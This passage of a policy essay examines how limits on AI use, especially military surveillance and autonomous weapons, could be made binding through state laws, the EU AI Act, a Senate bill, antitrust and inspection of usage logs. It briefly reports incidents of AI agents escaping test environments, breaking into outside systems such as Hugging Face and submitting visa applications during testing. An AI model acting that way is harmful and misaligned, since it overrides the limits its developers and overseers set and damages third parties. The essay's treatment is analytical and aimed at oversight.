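O'Keefe's solution resembles the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Congress would ban AI by default from certain sensitive functions, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence. The executive could develop and test a system for one of these functions, but could use it only after Congress passed a law approving that particular system. If an agency wanted a model to search purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications for signs of crime, it would have to satisfy Congress that officials could not use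 the model to investigate only the president's opponents.

An agency can now usually go ahead if Congress does nothing, but under O'Keefe's rule it would have to wait for Congress to act. Congress would first have to pass the ban, perhaps over the veto of a president who stood to lose power. After that, a deadlocked Congress could block useful systems as easily as dangerous ones. O'Keefe calls such worries reasonable and proposes a new office of technical experts to advise Congress, though he doubts that this would be enough to "wake Congress from its current slumber".

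### Developers, until the law catches up

Amodei does not think companies should set these limits permanently. He told CBS that arguments between a company and the Pentagon were "not tenable in the long term" and that Congress needed to act. Because Congress is slow, he said, "in the meantime we do need to draw a line in the sand". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Google and OpenAI employees took a similar view in their brief, calling developers' contractual and technical limits "a vital safeguard" in "the absence of public law".

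Rozenshtein replies that a refusal cannot constrain the government, which will buy from someone else. He was mostly right, since the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. But Anthropic's refusal had some effect, mainly by drawing attention to the gap in the law. It made the disagreement public, and the criticism that followed led OpenAI to add its clause on purchased data.

It is also unclear when a temporary limit should end. The CBS interviewer suggested that if AI keeps advancing this quickly, the law will never catch up. Amodei answered that "there's only catching up once", because the issues are important but few. That seems optimistic, because he had just cited the speed of change as a reason to treat AI differently from aircraft.

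Congress could debate mass surveillance and vote to allow what Anthropic forbids. Anthropic should then drop its restriction if it is only a stopgap, but could keep it if a developer may always choose what to sell. Amodei talked about Congress imposing "some of these guardrails", but he did not say what he would do if Congress rejected them.

### What the disagreement depends on

#### Is existing law adequate?

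The Pentagon holds that federal law already prevents mass surveillance of Americans and that internal policies restrict autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argued in a joint brief to the Washington court with the Center for Democracy & Technology that existing law is inadequate when agencies apply AI to the enormous datasets they hold.

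The evidence supports the ACLU's account of what the law allows, since defence agencies already buy Americans' data without warrants. But whether they should be allowed to do this is a question of values, because someone who thinks catching spies justifies the loss of privacy could accept every fact in the ACLU's brief and still support the practice.

Another reason Michael gave for refusing written limits was that the military has to prepare for what China does with AI. This is a serious argument about weapons, because an enemy's autonomous drones might react faster than any human operator. But it does not apply to domestic surveillance, which, as Amodei pointed out, does not help the United States keep up with its adversaries.

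#### Is a usage limit a product specification or a policy decision?

An aircraft maker that warns that a wing will fail above a certain speed is describing its product, while one that forbids flights over a certain country is making policy. One test is whether the limit would still make sense if the product improved.

By that test, Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability is a specification. Evidence could settle it, such as the rates at which a model and a human crew each mistake civilians for soldiers. He gave no such figures in his statement or the interview.

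But he also had an objection that better models would not remove. He imagined ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group, with no human soldiers to question an order. Astral Codex Ten considers this objection more important than reliability, because soldiers sometimes refuse when a ruler tells them to shoot protesters. A perfectly reliable drone army would make the problem worse. The weapons restriction is therefore partly a specification and partly policy, while the surveillance restriction is almost entirely policy.

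Several free speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, offered an argument that would protect both trained refusals and contractual restrictions. They told the California court that Anthropic's choices about Claude's output are a form of expression, and that the government may not make Claude "express ideas that Anthropic does not wish to express". The argument fits a trained refusal better than the two restrictions, which were contract terms on how the Pentagon could use the model.

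#### Is refusing a sale different from controlling operations?

Both sides accept that a company may refuse to sell and the government may refuse to buy. They disagree about a supplier whose product the military already uses. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO* reports that Amodei told investors Anthropic did not see itself as having "an operational role".

A buyer who knows about a condition before delivery can plan around it or choose another supplier, but a condition that first appears during an operation may leave the buyer no alternative. The Pentagon knew about the two restrictions from the start, but the exceptions by telephone that Michael described would have been harder to plan around.

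Amodei said military officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months, or longer. He meant this as a criticism of the ban, but it also supports O'Neill's argument, because a supplier that is so hard to replace has power over its customer even if it does not want it. Amodei's offer to keep supplying Claude during the transition reduced that power, and it is hard to see what more a company could do while still refusing.

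#### Does the answer depend on who governs?

Sam Altman suggested that companies should not set these limits. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, apparently referring to Anthropic. The dates count against this charge, because government users had worked under Anthropic's two restrictions since 2024, before Trump returned to office.

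Some reasons for limits also apply under any president. O'Keefe points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own values and can face prosecution for obeying illegal orders, which makes abuses harder to carry out. An AI system could do the work of a whole department without either restraint. How far to restrict the government because of this danger depends partly on values and on whether one fears an abusive government more than a weak one.

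Rozenshtein calls siding with Anthropic against this administration "the easy case". He asks readers to imagine that xAI refuses to let a more normal administration in 2029 use its models for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the new president should be able to drop xAI, which Anthropic's position would allow. But anyone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse would have to defend xAI's as well. Supporters of Hegseth's designation would also have to accept that the next defence secretary could try the same thing on xAI.

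## What would bind better than a voluntary policy?

A limit on AI is more likely to hold if whoever set it cannot drop it alone and if someone else can detect and punish a breach. Several laws and proposals would help create these conditions, but most bind companies, while the Pentagon dispute was about what a government may do.

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Failure it addresses best |
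|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large AI developers | A company breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large AI developers | A company breaks its own framework |
| Liability suits | California's case against OpenAI is pending | Mainly companies | A company rewrites its promise, then causes harm |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers selling in the EU, and some civilian agencies | A company's promise is too weak or vague |
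| White House accord | First deadlines on 31 December | Nobody | None reliably |
| Senate defence provisions | Not law | The Pentagon | The government changes its own rules or switches supplier |
| Joint commitments | Legally risky | Companies that join | The customer goes to a rival |
| Outside verification of use | Mostly proposals | Whoever admits the inspectors | Nobody notices a breach |

### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

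California's SB 53 makes a frontier safety framework legally binding on the company that wrote it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

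Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If it fails to do either, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. When xAI published its finished framework three months late in 2025, it faced only criticism.

The law also gives the state information it would otherwise lack. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. CalMatters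 notes that these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials can learn about a danger before a model's release but the public cannot.

SB 53 is much more effective against a company that plainly breaks its promises than against one that rewrites them. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the earlier example of a model that can carry out cyberattacks, the developer could still raise its threshold in April and release the model in May, as long as it justified the change.

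The California law sets no minimum standard for how strict a company's framework must be. A court would struggle to find that a company had broken a promise to "consider" a pause, so the threat of a penalty may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

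The penalty is small for companies of this size. Anthropic earned $1 million in less than 40 minutes at the run rate it announced in February 2026. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which may worry it more than the fine.

SB 53 would not have helped Anthropic keep its two restrictions on the Pentagon. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and its definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer could let the Pentagon use its model for every lawful purpose and still comply with the law.

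#### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives the state more power to add detail later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, so she signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

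Those amendments brought the act closer to California's law and reduced its penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million (previously $10 million) and each later one up to $3 million (previously $30 million). Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California usually requires. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, so enforcement depends on state officials.

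*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls some of the act's provisions "a marked departure" from California's. The most promising difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. If the office specified what a framework must contain, companies would find it harder to satisfy the law with a vague one.

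#### Enforcement and federal opposition

New York has had nothing to enforce yet. California's first official summary of safety incidents should come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services has to begin publishing yearly reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The reports will contain only anonymised totals, so readers may not learn which companies had the incidents.

Both laws also face opposition from the federal government. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an executive order in which President Trump suggested ways to challenge state AI laws, such as arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress.

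### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can also be liable for harm it never promised to prevent. California is testing this against OpenAI, whose AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

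If courts accept this argument, a company would gain little protection by rewriting its safety policy. A court would ask whether the company took adequate care, and deleting a promise the month before an accident might make the company look worse. Vague wording wouldn't help much either, because the court could compare the company's conduct with what a careful developer would have done.

A serious drawback of liability is that it works mainly after someone has suffered harm. A case can take years, by which time the developer may have released several newer models. Fear of liability could also make companies less open. A frank report that a model might escape its test environment is useful to outside reviewers, but it would also help a plaintiff prove that an escape was foreseeable. The state could reduce this problem by treating candid disclosure as evidence of care.

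Lawsuits are much less effective against governments. American law lets people sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but not for combat activities in wartime or for harm suffered in a foreign country. The families of the children killed at the Minab school would therefore have almost no chance of winning damages for negligence in an American court, even if they could prove that a model helped choose the target. Military contractors also have some protection if they followed the government's specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about.

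### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the power to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which neither SB 53 nor a company's own policy does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, but those that don't sign it must still obey the law.

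Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $14 billion, the fine could reach $420 million, which is 420 times California's maximum for one violation.

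These powers address two failures that SB 53 mostly does not. The Commission can find that a developer failed to reduce a risk even if the developer rewrote its framework to permit a dangerous release, or if the framework was too vague to forbid anything. Switching to another developer would also be less useful, because the rules apply to every developer that sells in the EU.

#### The first possible investigations

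The Commission's first major test concerns the break-ins by AI agents. Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into these incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said publicly only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

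The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers questioned that interpretation in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so coverage may depend on whether the companies were already selling the models involved.

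A broad reading of the exemption would leave a large gap. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage during a test as after release, and companies often test their most capable models before they have finished adding safeguards. Developers need to try dangerous things in a laboratory to learn how to prevent them, but that only justifies exempting contained experiments, and these agents escaped containment.

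#### The military exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a company runs them. If a European army used a model to select targets, the Act would not regulate that system. The developer would still have duties for the general-purpose model if it also sold it to the European public, but those duties would not let the Commission supervise the army.

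The Act restricts some civilian uses of AI by European governments. It bans social scoring, for example, and restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. If an army lent a surveillance system to the police, the military exclusion would no longer cover it. The Act does not restrict the military uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about, and the Pentagon's use of a model in the United States is also outside the EU's jurisdiction.

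### The White House accord

Each signatory of the White House accord must form an internal team and hire an auditor. It must also announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. According to Stan, its minimum standards are due by 31 January, and by then it must also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

Companies face no penalty for missing the accord's deadlines (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Basu sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

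A company that missed the deadline could still suffer in other ways. Journalists will probably ask in January who hired an auditor, and investors may too. A company that falsely claimed to have hired one could also face a case for deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission has long brought such cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

The administration could also retaliate informally. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic incident prompted this first action.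 A State Department spokesman said a model had submitted visa applications during testing.

That kind of pressure might get a company to meet a deadline, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. Officials could punish a company they dislike for missing a deadline and overlook the same failure by one they like. They could also press a company to weaken a safeguard, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic. The accord's commitments cover only the companies' own controls, so they don't restrain the government.

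The accord does not legally bind the companies or the government, but it could become a step toward binding law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. But Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

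### Writing limits into American law

A statute on military AI would apply whichever company supplied the model. If Congress banned a use, "any lawful use" contracts would no longer permit it, and OpenAI, Google and xAI would not have to persuade the Pentagon to accept a new clause.

#### What the Senate bill would do

The most important proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the yearly defence authorisation act. It largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

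The draft would write into law an existing directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase would still be vague, but the draft adds more concrete requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to maintain a database of failures and near misses, and AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

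These rules would probably still allow the drones in the earlier example, which attack missile launchers without anyone approving each strike. The officer who chose the area and the target type could claim to have exercised appropriate judgment. But someone would have to be able to call off the attack, and investigators could later examine why a drone targeted a particular vehicle. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. So the committee wants to regulate these weapons, not ban them.

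The draft's ban on domestic surveillance appears broader. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. This seems to cover the intelligence unit that analysed the movements of a whole city near a naval base. However, the Arms Control Association finds the draft less specific about surveillance than other Democratic senators' bills. A short, general ban leaves Pentagon lawyers more to interpret, including whether a single search of purchased data counts as tracking.

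#### Which failures a statute would fix

The draft would greatly limit the Pentagon's ability to rewrite its own rules. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive a limit set by statute. A president could still ask Congress to change the law, or claim a constitutional power to ignore it in wartime, but either would be harder and more visible than amending a directive.

Detecting violations would remain difficult. The committee would rely partly on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but Hegseth has halved that office's staff, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Lawsuits may not help either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages.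 People who do not know that a model has analysed their location records would have the same problem. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomes the draft's privacy assessments, which could help if Congress or an independent inspector reads them.

#### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House version instead ordered the Pentagon to update its own policies on AI and autonomous weapons. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

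The difference between the two versions matters because an order to update a policy would still let the Pentagon decide what the policy says. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include firm limits in the final act. Congress had enacted none of these limits by early December.

The previous year's defence act shows how much easier it is to pass procedural rules. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act's notable provisions include a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. These may give Congress better information, but they do not forbid either of the uses that Anthropic refused.

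### Joint commitments among laboratories

If Congress does not act, laboratories could try to set limits together. Joint limits would make it harder for the Pentagon to replace one company with a competitor, as it did with Anthropic, and each company would lose less by showing restraint.

The main obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

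The subscribers have to show that an agreement existed. Several executives can favour a slowdown without having agreed to one, and companies are allowed to lobby the government together for a law that slows them all. A pact between companies to delay models would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. A safety motive might not be a defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

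A joint refusal of the Pentagon's terms would raise a related problem. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped taking cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. Laboratories that refused to support mass surveillance would not be asking for more money, which should give them a better defence. But a company already in a dispute with the government might not want to test that defence in court.

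Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to add an exemption to the same yearly defence bill. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found in November that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

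Antitrust guidance could be enough to let companies share test methods or warn each other about a dangerous capability, because neither requires anyone to sell less. An agreement to delay models or refuse a customer would probably need an exemption from antitrust law. Congress should keep any exemption narrow, because companies could use a broad one to divide customers or raise prices while claiming to act for safety. Even a lawful agreement would bind only its members, so the Pentagon could still turn to a company that stayed out or build its own model.

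### Checking how a customer uses a model

Every limit on use, whether in a contract or a statute, needs someone who can find out when the customer breaks it. Independent reviewers such as METR have begun to examine laboratories from the inside, but checking a laboratory's safety claims reveals little about what an army does with the model afterwards. Inspectors would need evidence from the army's own systems to find that out.

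A log that the customer cannot secretly edit might bind better than a voluntary policy. Each time someone used the model, the system would record the request and a short digital fingerprint calculated from that record and the one before it. If an official deleted an entry, the fingerprints after it would no longer match. An inspector who regularly received copies of the latest fingerprint could detect the change without ever holding secret records.

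The computer chips could provide further evidence, because some can produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded. An inspector could use this to confirm that a classified network was running the approved model with its filters switched on, without reading the prompts. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended work on audit trails and secure hardware for AI. Neither would show what happened after an analyst copied the model's answer into another system, or whether an officer really reviewed a target before approving it.

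Inspectors would still need to read some of the requests, and a random sample is much better for finding frequent violations than rare ones. If staff send a million requests in a month and 1,000 of them are for a forbidden surveillance programme, an inspector who reads 3,000 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 1,000. If only ten requests break the rules, the chance falls to about 3%. Sampling could work quite well against mass surveillance, which requires many requests unless staff can bundle them into a few large ones. It would be a poor way to find a few unlawful strikes. Investigators would do better to examine every attack that killed civilians.

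The inspectors would need security clearances and should be independent of both the commander they inspect and the company that supplied the model. They could work for an inspector general or for Congress, and report violations to the intelligence and armed services committees without publishing military secrets. This would also answer part of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, because an inspector who can report a violation does not need the power to switch off a model during an operation.

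But a government has to let inspectors in, and an agency that wants fewer limits has little reason to volunteer. A supplier could demand inspections in its contract, but the Pentagon could then buy from a competitor that didn't. Congress could make inspections a condition of funding military AI, which would apply to every supplier, and inspectors could check the target records proposed in the Senate draft.
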